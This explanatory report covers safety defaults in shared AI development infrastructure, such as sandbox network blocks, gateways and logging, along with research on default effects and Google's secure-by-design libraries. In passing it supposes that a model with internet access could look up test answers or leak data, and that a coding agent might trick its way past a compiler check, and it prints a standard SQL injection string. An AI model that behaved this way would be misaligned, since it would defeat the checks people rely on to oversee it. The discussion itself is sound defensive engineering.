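# Shared development infrastructure and default safeguards in AI development

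## What is shared development infrastructure, and how can it carry a safeguard?

Shared development infrastructure is the tools and services that many teams use to build, test and run their systems. In AI development, it includes the code libraries that train and load models, the machines that teams rent from cloud companies, the programs that test models and the logs that record their activity. Few teams build much of this themselves. They get it from a platform group in their own company, a supplier or an open-source project, along with many settings that somebody else chose.

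A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses one. Some defaults affect safety, such as whether a test program can reach the internet or whether the platform records each request to a model. Whoever runs the platform can therefore have a safeguard on by default in every project. Individual teams do not have to choose or build the safeguard, and may not even know it is there.

### One team, seven layers

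A hypothetical team of six at an insurance company wants a model to summarise claims. The details vary by company, but the route such a team takes is common.

The team's first lines of code import a library, a collection of ready-made code. It will probably be PyTorch, which handles the mathematics of neural networks, or Transformers, which the company Hugging Face maintains for loading and running models. A library's maintainers set its defaults, and a new release can change them for everyone who uses it. In December 2025, the PyTorch Foundation (2025) reported that version 5 of Transformers had switched fully to PyTorch by default. That was an engineering decision unrelated to safety, but a safety setting would reach users the same way.

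When the team saves its code, an automated build pipeline assembles the program, runs checks and packages the result. The pipeline's vendor supplies the initial settings, and the insurer's platform engineers usually add more, such as a scan for passwords left in the code.

To test the model, the team runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code or model inside it can access. Platform or security engineers normally set those limits. The sandbox contains an evaluation harness, which is software that runs tests on a model, scores its answers and records what happened. The harness's maintainers decide which tests run by default and how much of each run is recorded.

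The model belongs to an outside provider, so every request passes through a model gateway, a single entry point that holds the access keys and forwards the traffic. The gateway is a natural place for a guardrail, a check that can block, change or report a model's inputs, outputs or actions. The provider applies its own filters before the insurer adds any, so both set defaults. Each request is also logged. The insurer's platform, security and legal staff decide what to log and how long to keep it, and they may attach a monitor, an automated system that reads logs or live activity and raises alerts.

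At release, the product runs in a cloud account. The cloud company sets the initial defaults, such as whether new storage is private or public, and the insurer's administrators tighten or loosen them. The product has dozens of safety settings even if the six people on the team made no decisions about safety.

### From advice to enforcement

A platform can implement a safeguard weakly or strongly. Suppose the insurer wants test jobs to have no internet access. With access, a model could look up the answers to its test, send out customer data or act on real websites. Below are five example versions of this rule, from weakest to strongest.

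| Step | How the rule reaches a test job | How a team gets internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice | The engineering handbook asks teams to cut the connection | It does nothing; the connection is open |
| Template | The starter file for new test jobs has the connection set to "off" | It edits the line, or starts from another file |
| Default that can be switched off | The platform starts every test job without a connection | It changes one setting |
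| Default that needs an exemption | As above, but the setting works only for jobs on an approved list | It applies, gives a reason and waits |
| Enforced policy | A network rule outside the job drops its traffic | It cannot; the platform's owners would have to change the rule |

Written advice relies entirely on readers to apply it. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, published by Google's security engineers in 2024, proposes that well-known software flaws persist for decades because teams find sound guidance too difficult to apply everywhere and every time. One of its examples is close to the network rule. An engineer sets up a production environment by hand from a written playbook, makes a typing error or misjudges how one vendor's device differs from another's, and exposes an internal service to the public internet. Saying that the engineer should have been more careful does not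 help.

British finance gives a rough idea of how far practice can lag behind written rules. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's conduct regulator for finance, published a survey of 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 94% of those 105 had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, with similar shares for leakage testing and periodic system reviews. The gap is wide, though some firms may have judged these checks unnecessary rather than neglected them.

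A template helps only the teams that copy it, and they get the version that exists when they copy it. If the platform group later finds and fixes a flaw in the template, earlier copies will still have the flaw.

A safe default makes a bigger difference than advice or a template, which protects a team only if the team acts on it. When the platform closes the connection automatically, a team that is new, busy, or has never thought about networks gets the safe setting, and is exposed only if it changes that setting.

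An exemption is recorded permission for a named team or job to depart from a default or an enforced policy. Requiring one adds some delay, but it gives the platform group a list of every job with a connection and the reason for it, which someone has to maintain. Google exempts some older application components from its safe-library rules on a "legacy" basis until someone rewrites them, and those components account for part of the remaining risk.

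An enforced policy is a rule that the platform applies automatically and a team cannot switch off by itself. In the example, the block is set in the network, so the team cannot change it by editing its own files. The insurer can still grant an exemption, but somebody on the platform side has to write it into the rule.

Test jobs often have legitimate reasons to use a network, such as downloading packages, fetching data, or calling a model that runs elsewhere. A platform that blocks network access has to offer an internal copy of the packages and a path to the model gateway, or teams will try to bypass the block.

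### Why act on the platform?

The case for putting safeguards in shared development infrastructure is that a few engineers can make a decision that many teams inherit, and the company pays for the design only once. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that at Google, a small team of security engineers maintains the safe libraries and code checks for web applications and supports many thousands of developers.

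A little algebra shows when this pays. Let F be the cost of building the safeguard into the platform, b the cost to a team of building its own, and a the cost to a team of adapting to the shared one. With N teams, the shared version is cheaper when

F + N × a < N × b, that is, when N > F ÷ (b − a).

If the platform work takes 400 days, a home-made safeguard 10 days and adaptation 2 days, the break-even point is 50 teams. These figures are invented and leave out upkeep, which would raise F for the platform and b for everyone else. The comparison also favours the home-made option by assuming that every team would build one.

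The saving depends on the teams having similar needs. According to the abstract of *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, the investment spreads across many applications when designers build the platform for a common type of application, such as a web or mobile app, because applications of one type face many of the same threats. Test jobs for models seem similar enough. Most of them load a model, give it tasks and record scores, so one network rule can suit nearly all of them. It is harder to write one guardrail that suits both an insurer's claims summariser and a chemistry research tool.

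The drawback of having so few people control the setting is that a bug in the shared network rule would leave every test job in the company open at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning one fault that disables a safeguard for everyone who depends on it. Fifty separately built versions would probably have failed at different times and in different ways.

### A three-factor model

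How much good can a default do? A crude model, meant only as an illustration, multiplies three fractions:

risk reduction = coverage × share keeping the default × effectiveness of the safeguard.

Coverage is the share of work, or of risk, that passes through the platform. Effectiveness is the fraction of harm that the safeguard prevents where it is switched on. Suppose 80% of the insurer's teams use the platform, 90% of those keep the connection closed, and a closed connection prevents half of the harm that test jobs would otherwise do. The safeguard would then reduce that harm by 36% across the insurer (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36).

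Even that estimate is too high, because it weights teams equally rather than by the risk they carry. The fifth of teams that stay off the platform are unlikely to be a random sample, and may be the research groups with unusual hardware and the most capable models. If they carry half the risk, coverage falls to 50% and the result to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 22.5%. The same correction applies to the teams that switch the safeguard off. If they make up a tenth of the platform's users but carry 30% of its risk, the result falls to 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 17.5%, less than half the first estimate.

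The model also helps a platform group decide what to work on. Persuading every covered team to keep the default would alone raise the 22.5% to 25%. Improving the safeguard from 50% to 60% effective would instead raise it to 27%, and bringing half of the risk now outside the platform onto it would raise it to nearly 34%. A group that concentrates on tightening the rule for teams it already covers may therefore be working on the least useful of the three factors.

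Moving from a switchable default to an enforced policy raises the share of teams that keep the safeguard, but it doesn't raise coverage or effectiveness and can lower both. A strict rule can drive teams off the platform, which reduces coverage. It can also encourage box-ticking, where people meet the recorded requirement without achieving its purpose. If the harness runs the required test and records a pass but nobody looks at the answers, effectiveness is close to zero, however many teams comply.

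### How many teams really share a platform?

The argument assumes that most teams build on the same few pieces of infrastructure, which is largely true of machine-learning libraries. Meta (2025) reported that PyTorch was used for 63% of training models and 70% of AI research implementations. Meta created PyTorch and has an incentive to report a high figure, but academic studies also show wide reliance on a few libraries. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face's public site, found that Transformers was the most common library there. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) mapped dependencies among open-source packages in a graph of 13,486 nodes. The five best-connected nodes had an average of 1,207 dependents each, and Transformers affected more than 1,300 packages directly or indirectly.

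Few packages are as widely shared as those hubs. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the code of 52 language models and found that 60.1% of packages appeared only once, while 11% appeared more than ten times. So a few maintainers can reach nearly everybody, but no single group can reach the many packages that are rarely used. Many safeguards also don't belong in a library, because it can control how a program loads a file but can hardly control whether a test job can reach the internet.

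A network rule belongs with the cloud account, where the evidence is more mixed. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from the market researcher Synergy showing that Amazon held 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Together they held 61% of a market worth $168 billion that quarter. Their combined share had risen from 61% to 63% over the two years to late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but has since fallen back as newcomers such as SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten.

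But these are shares of revenue, and a few very large customers can account for much of it. Much computing also happens outside the cloud. The research firm Omdia put cloud at 36% of all workloads in 2025, level with companies' own premises, according to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. A survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, covered developers who use Django, a Python framework for building websites. About 44% of them hosted applications on their own or rented virtual servers, and 36% used a major cloud provider. Their choice of build pipeline was more concentrated, with 51% using GitHub Actions and 26% GitLab. Django developers are not necessarily AI developers, but their answers are a reason not to treat market share as the share of developers a provider reaches.

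Finance is more concentrated. DIGIT reported that the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships in the 2026 British survey. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three providers' share at 73% for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data, although the survey's respondents and scope have changed since. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that the top three clouds serve more than 80% of the industry worldwide.

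The Cambridge survey also found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI, 57% used Google and 35% used Anthropic. Those shares add up to 168%, so the average respondent used between one and two of these three providers, and a guardrail at any one of them would cover only part of many firms' traffic. Estimates of which provider leads differ widely. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gave OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models. The mid-2025 figures from Menlo Ventures in heise online's *Changing of the guard* put Anthropic first with 32% and OpenAI at 25%. Both estimates come from venture investors and deserve some suspicion, but in both, a few companies take most of the business.

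A few developers also once dominated the models that anyone can download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of cumulative downloads before late 2022. But when a team runs such a model on its own machines, its requests don't pass through the developer's gateway or appear in the developer's logs.

Coverage of 80% is therefore plausible for cloud providers in finance if we count relationships and three rival companies all adopt the same default. That figure looks too high for AI development as a whole.

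### One company or a whole industry

Who controls a safeguard depends on whether the infrastructure is shared within one company or across an industry. A company's platform group knows the company's projects. Within the company, it can demand a reason for an exemption, read the logs and, if management backs it, enforce a rule. A cloud provider or a library's maintainers reach thousands of companies but know little about what each is building. They also have customers or users to lose, so they would probably favour mild defaults that any customer can change, and leave strict policies to the customer.

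In the British survey, almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of all systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This suggests that an internal platform can easily repay its cost at the ten large firms, and that ten platform groups could together reach a good part of the sector's AI. A firm with eight systems is far below the break-even point of 50 in the example above, so it will mostly use the defaults its suppliers have set.

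Such a firm is usually in a poor position to check those settings. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the third-party AI systems they use, against 77% for systems they had built themselves. Wraight adds that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts instead. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported AI systems, but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material.

All these surveys count suppliers, not how many of a company's own teams go through its gateway or sandbox. An internal safeguard depends on that coverage. A company has to measure it for itself, and the jobs that bypass the platform are the hardest to find.

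## How strongly do defaults change what people do?

The three-factor model needs a figure for the share of teams that keep a default, and the 90% in the insurer example was invented. Behavioural scientists have measured similar shares in other settings for more than two decades. They usually offer two groups the same choice, but one group gets the option only if they ask for it (opt-in), while the other gets it unless they decline (opt-out). The difference in uptake between the groups is the default effect.

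On average, defaults have a large effect on what people do, but the size of that effect varies enormously. In two of the most famous applications of defaults, people's initial choices were a poor predictor of the final result.

### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses a framework of three explanations for why people keep defaults: changing a default takes effort, the default implies a recommendation, and people judge other options against it. These explanations lead to different predictions about what an engineer who finds that a test job has no internet connection will do.

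People keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort. They have to find the setting, understand it and change it. If effort were the only reason, a safeguard that can be switched off would do little for software teams, because an engineer can edit a configuration file in seconds and a coding agent can do it even faster. The default would stay in place mainly where the setting is obscure or getting an exemption takes days.

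People may also take a default as advice from whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted their source. A new engineer may assume that the security group closed the connection for a good reason, while a colleague who thinks the group blocks everything to protect itself will see an obstacle. If people do treat defaults as advice, a one-line comment explaining the setting could do more to persuade them to keep it than an extra confirmation screen.

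Finally, people can come to judge the alternatives against the default. They tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, which favors whatever they already have. Closing the internet connection takes something away from a team whose test jobs have had access for two years, but not from a new project that started with it closed. The same setting should therefore stay in place more often in new projects than in old ones.

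### A large average with a wide spread

In a meta-analysis of 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people, Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

The statistic d is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.68 means the average person in the opt-out group scores higher than about 75% of the opt-in group. In the 38 results that involved a yes-or-no choice, an opt-out default raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average. An increase of that size would raise a safeguard's adoption from, say, 40% of teams to 67%.

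The interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, so it can't predict what a particular default will do. Individual results varied much more widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a clear negative effect. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones, but most of the variation remained after the analysis accounted for the subject, the type of study and the three mechanisms.

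Two trained raters scored how far each study's design relied on each mechanism. Defaults that looked like a recommendation or like the status quo had larger effects, but effort made no detectable difference. The test was weak, because the raters had to guess at psychology from study descriptions and few of the studies varied effort much. It therefore gives platform engineers, whose users can undo most settings easily, little assurance that their defaults will hold. Real institutions do vary effort a lot. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later demanded a notarised statement. A platform group makes a similar change when it replaces a switch with an exemption form.

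According to a recent review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, how much a nudge affects people depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. If this holds for engineers, turning internet access off by default will mostly help teams that are willing to work without it but would never have got round to turning it off themselves. Teams that badly want internet access will turn it back on.

### Do the averages survive correction?

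A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. In 2022, researchers debated in the journal PNAS whether nudges work at all. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Critics objected in two letters that researchers and journals prefer to publish successes, which inflates any average of published results.

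*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) estimated how the average effect of nudges would change if unpublished failures were counted. It fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also reported corrected averages near zero and emphasised how much the results varied, but named defaults as an exception.

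The breakdown by Maier and colleagues gives that exception some support. After their correction, the estimated effect was 0.00 for nudges that provide information and 0.01 for nudges that assist people with a decision. Defaults belong to a third group, "decision structure" (*How well do nudges work*), whose estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12. The interval ran from 0 to 0.43, and it was unclear from the data whether there was an effect. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if an effect existed as if none did. The group also contains other ways of arranging options, so neither number is an estimate for defaults alone.

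Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) argued in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their statistics blog Data Colada, that both the original average and the corrected one are meaningless. They looked up the food studies with the most extreme results. In the most successful, a cafeteria served 50% larger pasta portions, and customers ate more pasta (d = 3.08). In the least successful, a menu listed its vegetarian dishes in a separate section, and fewer people chose them (d = −0.24). The midpoint of these two effects, 1.42, would not help anyone plan a third intervention. Barbara Rolls, one of the pasta researchers, told them that her study had not involved nudging.

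They also suggest that publication bias could work in reverse for defaults, because researchers may not bother to test something they think everyone already knows. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies, they found signs that larger effects were underreported, and filling the gaps raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

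In 2026, *What is the Effect of Nudging?* re-examined the corrections. Of the published effects, 91% are positive. The models behind both letters assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so if the curve's centre is near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Such results are scarce, which would then have to be because researchers left them unpublished. The data fit another explanation equally well, in which few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a great deal. Even in the letters' own models, the positive effects average 0.26 in one and 0.44 in the other.

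Those last two figures are less impressive than they look. The positive half of any wide bell curve has a fairly large average, even when the whole curve is centred on zero, and a platform group cannot know in advance which half its default will fall in. The argument about symmetry is much better, particularly for defaults, because it is hard to see why half of all pre-selected options should make people less likely to choose them.

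Later, broader work has not reproduced the high averages for behavioural interventions in general. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after it, again with a lot of unexplained variation. For defaults specifically, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reported an average of 0.58 from 14 effects, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults therefore probably work better than most nudges, but it is risky to plan on an effect of 0.68.

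Simmons and colleagues cite organ donation as a default whose large effect is beyond reasonable doubt. This is true of the number of people on the register, but whether it is also true of the number of donors is a separate question.

### Organ donation: registered consent and actual donors

A 2003 study compared consent to organ donation in 11 European countries. In the seven countries with opt-out systems, an average of 98% of people counted as consenting, compared with about 15% in the four with opt-in systems. But people in the opt-out countries counted as consenting if they had not objected, and some may not have known they could object.

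Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, tracked the number of deceased donors in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to an opt-out system. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of policy, and the switch had no detectable effect. The central estimate of the switch's effect was a fall of 1.7%, with a range that included a small rise.

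Background growth of 2.7% a year compounds to about 30% in a decade, and in a simple before-and-after comparison all of it would look like an effect of the new law. This is Dallacker and colleagues' main objection to earlier long-run studies, including those behind the more favourable review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020). That review found higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under opt-out systems, though it called the default one factor among many. The newer study is also limited, because it had usable data for only five of the 39 opt-out countries it identified.

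England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out consent in 2020, too late for that analysis. Under English law, an adult who has recorded no decision is deemed to consent, but donation can still go ahead only with the family's support (NHS Organ Donation, 2026). Family refusals weaken the effect of the default. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026) report in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* that families in both countries refuse in more than half of the cases where the only sign of consent is that the person never objected. Families are much more willing to support donation when the person actively registered a "yes".

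In England, the share of approached families who consented to donation fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. The law did not produce the hoped-for increase, but it may not have caused the decline. A government-commissioned evaluation described it as an unlikely cause, and public confidence in the health service dropped over the same years.

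Among all potential donors in the Netherlands, consent went from 33.8% before the change to 35.8% after it, a difference that could be chance. The published table swaps the labels on these two rows, as the yearly donor counts show. Family consent rose more, from 42% in 2019 to 56% in 2025, partly because the Netherlands now records a status for every adult. Staff no longer approach many of the families of people who registered a "no", so those families' refusals are no longer counted. A platform group could get a similarly inflated figure by reporting the share of jobs that keep a safeguard after the teams that dislike it have left the platform.

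Defaults may also reduce people's other efforts toward the same goal. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* found that a switch to opt-out organ donation was followed by a statistically insignificant 7% rise in deceased donors and a 29% fall in living donors. Follow-up studies traced the fall to a belief that deceased donors were already meeting the need. Similarly, engineers who know the platform scans their code for leaked passwords might become less careful about keeping passwords out of it.

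### Pensions: a strong start that fades

Many American employers offer a retirement savings plan called a 401(k) and add money to what employees put in. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company that began enrolling new employees automatically. Of those employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of people hired in the year before, who had to sign up.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001), in *For Better or for Worse*, found that after three years half of automatically enrolled savers still contributed at the low default rate and kept all their contributions in the cautious default fund. On average, the low rate and cautious fund roughly cancelled out the gain from having more savers, although far fewer people ended up with no savings. Similarly, if a platform group's logging default keeps records for seven days, many teams will keep only seven days of records,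 including some that would have chosen ninety if they had been required to choose.

More than two decades later, several of the same economists studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in the saving rate, or both (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024, *Smaller than We Thought?*). They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. A calculation in the style of the early papers suggested that these policies raise saving by 2.6% of income, but the full accounting gave 0.6%, which is 77% less.

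Much of the difference arises because employees who were not automatically enrolled raised their contributions on their own and gradually caught up. Turnover also reduced the effect. Between 43% and 90% of employees had left their firm within five years, some of them before the employer's contributions fully belonged to them. People who left withdrew 42% of their balances as cash.

Fewer employees accepted automatic increases than researchers had believed. An earlier study put acceptance at 85%, but it had mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. In the 21 plans examined in the 2024 paper, only 43% of employees moved to the higher rate on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Acceptance was higher in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, at 60% to 63%.

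A platform group could make the same measurement error by counting the teams that accept a network block, since nearly every team will accept one that has not yet blocked anything. A more useful measure is the share of teams that keep the block after it has stopped a job. If that share were 43% for the insurer, instead of the assumed 90%, the first estimate in the three-factor model would fall from 36% to about 17% (0.8 × 0.43 × 0.5). The default's own effect would be smaller still, because some of those teams would have closed the connection anyway, just as some employees would have saved anyway.

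### Do defaults move professionals?

Most people decide about pensions or organ donation a few times in their lives, and few are experts, whereas engineers change settings as a regular part of their job. Doctors are a closer comparison to engineers because they are highly trained, short of time, and make many decisions a day through software that somebody else configured.

When people have no strong preference, a default can determine almost all of their choices. Patel, Day and colleagues (2016) studied a health system that changed its electronic prescription screen so that patients received the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. Generic prescribing rose from about 75% to 98%, they report in *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record*. Most generics do the same job as the brand, so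 doctors have little reason to override the setting. The study only compared prescribing before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the increase.

Defaults have less effect when the decision calls for judgement. Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020) randomly varied the default number of opioid tablets on the prescription screen in two emergency departments (*Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns of Opioid Prescribing in Emergency Departments*). Each extra tablet in the default led doctors to prescribe about 0.19 more tablets.

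A much larger trial found the same pattern as in organ donation. *Default Palliative Care Consultation for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) tested an automatic order for a visit from palliative care specialists, who treat symptoms and help patients think through their options. Doctors at 11 American hospitals could cancel the order. The share of patients who got a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, close to the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for yes-or-no choices. However, the length of hospital stays, the trial's main outcome, did not change. Similarly, an AI platform could easily run an evaluation on every model without changing any decisions about those models.

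Researchers have studied software developers less, but mobile advertising provides useful evidence. To show adverts, an app maker usually installs a ready-made kit from an advertising network, and the kit's settings affect what it collects about users. *"We Can't Live Without Them!"* (Mhaidli, Zou and Schaub, 2019) surveyed and interviewed developers, mainly those working alone or in small companies. Many said they set up their adverts with profit or their users' wellbeing in mind, but they largely kept the network's default configuration. They also felt that they could do little about the risks to users and that others were responsible for them.

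This is probably the closest of these cases to a safety default, because the people choosing are technical, they could change the setting, and the harm falls mostly on others. It is also a warning, because inertia kept the network's commercial choices in place just as it would have kept privacy protections in place. However, the study relies on developers' self-reports and didn't test the effect of a different default.

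In *Deciding on Personalized Ads*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) asked 400 people with app development experience to choose between personalised and non-personalised adverts, and varied how they described the options. Participants who were shown explicit privacy consequences were about eleven times more likely to choose non-personalised adverts than those who saw no privacy information. The choice was hypothetical and the experiment changed the wording, not the default, but the result is good evidence that the way a choice is presented affects what technical people choose.

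### How far does this carry over to AI teams?

None of these studies observed a team building AI systems, so applying their results to AI development is a matter of judgement. The best guide to whether a team will keep a default is probably how much of a burden keeping it would be. A logging default adds almost no burden from day to day, and most engineers will never think about it. The generic-drug result therefore seems a fair comparison, and it is believable that 90% or more of teams would keep a logging default.

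Unlike a default pension contribution, a network connection that is closed by default can stop a job. An engineer whose download has just failed will look for the cause, find the setting and decide deliberately whether to change it. Defaults are weakest when people choose deliberately, so the falling acceptance of automatic pension increases looks like the better comparison. The platform group should expect far fewer than 90% of the affected teams to leave the setting unchanged.

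Teams also share their choices in a way that savers don't. If one engineer opens the connection to meet a deadline and saves the file, the next three projects may start from a copy of it. The unsafe setting is then the default for those projects, and people are as likely to leave it unchanged as any other default.

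## Do secure defaults in programming tools reduce vulnerabilities?

For more than a decade, Google's security engineers have been changing the company's programming tools so that ordinary code containing any of a few common software flaws will not build. This is stricter than most defaults, which an engineer can reverse in seconds. Reports of those flaws then fell close to zero. This is probably the best evidence that a safeguard in shared tools can work, although most of it comes from Google, and the method only suits hazards that engineers can define exactly.

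### Kern's claim

Christoph Kern (2024), a security engineer at Google, argues in *Secure by Design at Google* that a product's security comes largely from the tools its developers used, including the programming language, libraries, build system and production platform.

Careful developers with sound guidance are not enough to prevent vulnerabilities, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a certain mistake is possible, and its developers get each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance that the whole program is free of the mistake is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A reviewer who catches nine mistakes in ten raises that to about 90%, but a company with 300 such programs can still expect about 30 flaws among them.

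Kern compares software to an extension cord. A cord with a plug at each end would carry electricity, but anyone who connected it to the wall first would be holding live metal prongs. A warning label would not help much. Manufacturers instead put a socket on one end, so users don't have to remember to connect the wall end last.

The software equivalent is an invariant, a property that a system must keep true whatever its users do, even during an attack. In one of Kern's examples, every request to a web service must pass an authorisation check. A company can write this into its guidance and have reviewers look for the check, but a single forgotten check breaks the invariant. If the web framework runs the check before any request reaches a team's code, a reviewer can confirm the invariant by reading only the framework.

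### SQL injection, step by step

SQL is the language that many programs use to query databases. Suppose the insurer's staff search for claims by surname, and the program builds its query by joining fixed text to whatever the user typed:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = '" + typed + "'"
```

If someone types Jones, the database returns the claims of people called Jones. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker types text such as `x' OR '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after the x ends the surname early, so the database reads the rest as part of the instruction. Because '1'='1' is always true, the search returns every customer's claims.

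The standard advice is to put a placeholder in the query and send the typed text separately:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = ?"
```

The database then treats anything the user types as a surname. The advice is sound, but a reviewer will struggle to confirm that everyone has followed it. The usual database function accepts any string, and a finished string doesn't show where its parts came from, so the reviewer may have to trace the text back through several files. If a developer wraps the query in a helper function that accepts a search condition, everyone who calls the helper has to be careful too. Checking one query can require checking the whole program, and a later change anywhere in the program may invalidate that check.

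*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains how Google removed the need for this. A type is a label that identifies a value's kind to the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. Google's database library has a type called TrustedSqlString, which developers can make only by joining pieces of text from trusted sources, typically text a programmer wrote directly in the source code. The library's query function accepts only this type, so the first query above does not compile and the second does. An automated check stops developers from bypassing the library and calling the old function.

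In the simplest version, the library accepts only text from the source code. Every trusted string starts as text that a programmer wrote, and the only way to change it is to add more text that a programmer wrote. So no trusted string can contain anything a user typed.

Write P(q) for "query q contains only programmers' text". If 1,000 places in the code send queries, guidance and review require people to establish P(q) 1,000 times, and to do it again as the code changes. With the library, experts establish it once for the few functions that can create a trusted string:

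for every q of type TrustedSqlString, P(q) is true.

The compiler then checks on every build that each of the 1,000 places supplies the right type. If five functions can create trusted strings, people need to check those five functions instead of 1,000 places.

Much of the work lay in choosing P. Engineers want queries to be "safely constructed", but that is too vague for a compiler to check. Kern's version is narrower and rules out some harmless queries, so the platform needs exemptions. A team that can't do without the old function asks the experts to add its module to a central list, and the experts review the whole module first. Kern recommends that the error message name the safe alternative when the check blocks a developer, so that developers get the guidance when they need it.

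By design, a determined programmer can still get around the protection by rebuilding a user's text one letter at a time from fixed single letters, which the compiler would accept. Kern reports that this has not been a significant problem at Google, because such code looks so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. The method protects well-meaning programmers from their own mistakes. It is less clear whether coding agents belong in that group, since an agent told to make a build succeed may try tricks that a human programmer would be too embarrassed to submit.

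### Google's results on the web

The most detailed published results concern cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets code to run in someone else's browser as if it came from a site that person trusts. For example, if a search page includes the user's search term in its own code, an attacker can put a malicious script in the term and send people a link that runs the script when opened.

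*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) describes how Google applied its approach to the kind of XSS that arises in browser code. The compiler rejects the browser functions that can run text as code, and developers instead use safe versions that accept only special types. In early 2018, Google began requiring these checks for all its JavaScript, the main language of web pages. It automatically exempted existing code so nobody had to stop work to rewrite it.

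One product had 10 reported vulnerabilities of this kind in the year before its team adopted the method, two in the year of adoption and one in the year after. If nothing had changed, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. However, the team was an early and strict adopter, and the paper has no comparison product. The counts come mainly from outside researchers who report bugs for a reward, so they depend on how hard those researchers look.

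Across the company, this kind of XSS made up a steadily shrinking share of the high-priority vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. Other security measures could have caused that decline, but a growing proportion of the remaining XSS reports concerned old, exempt code, even though the amount of exempt code was falling. A general improvement in security would probably have helped old and new code alike, so this pattern is consistent with the new checks having made the difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and that a fine-grained controlled experiment would be exceedingly difficult at Google's scale.

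The longer-run figures show a larger drop. According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, a single large application such as Gmail once had tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year. Kern reports that hundreds of complex applications built on the hardened frameworks now average less than one report a year between them. Google Photos, which used the frameworks from the start, has never had one. In more than a decade, nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw in the hundreds of applications that use the safe database library. These are Google's own before-and-after numbers, but a fall this large is hard to attribute to researchers losing interest, especially while Google pays for the reports.

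The rule also placed little burden on developers. Over five months from October 2018, the security team received fewer than eight exemption requests a week, while developers made about 10,000 weekly submissions involving JavaScript. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files had an exemption.

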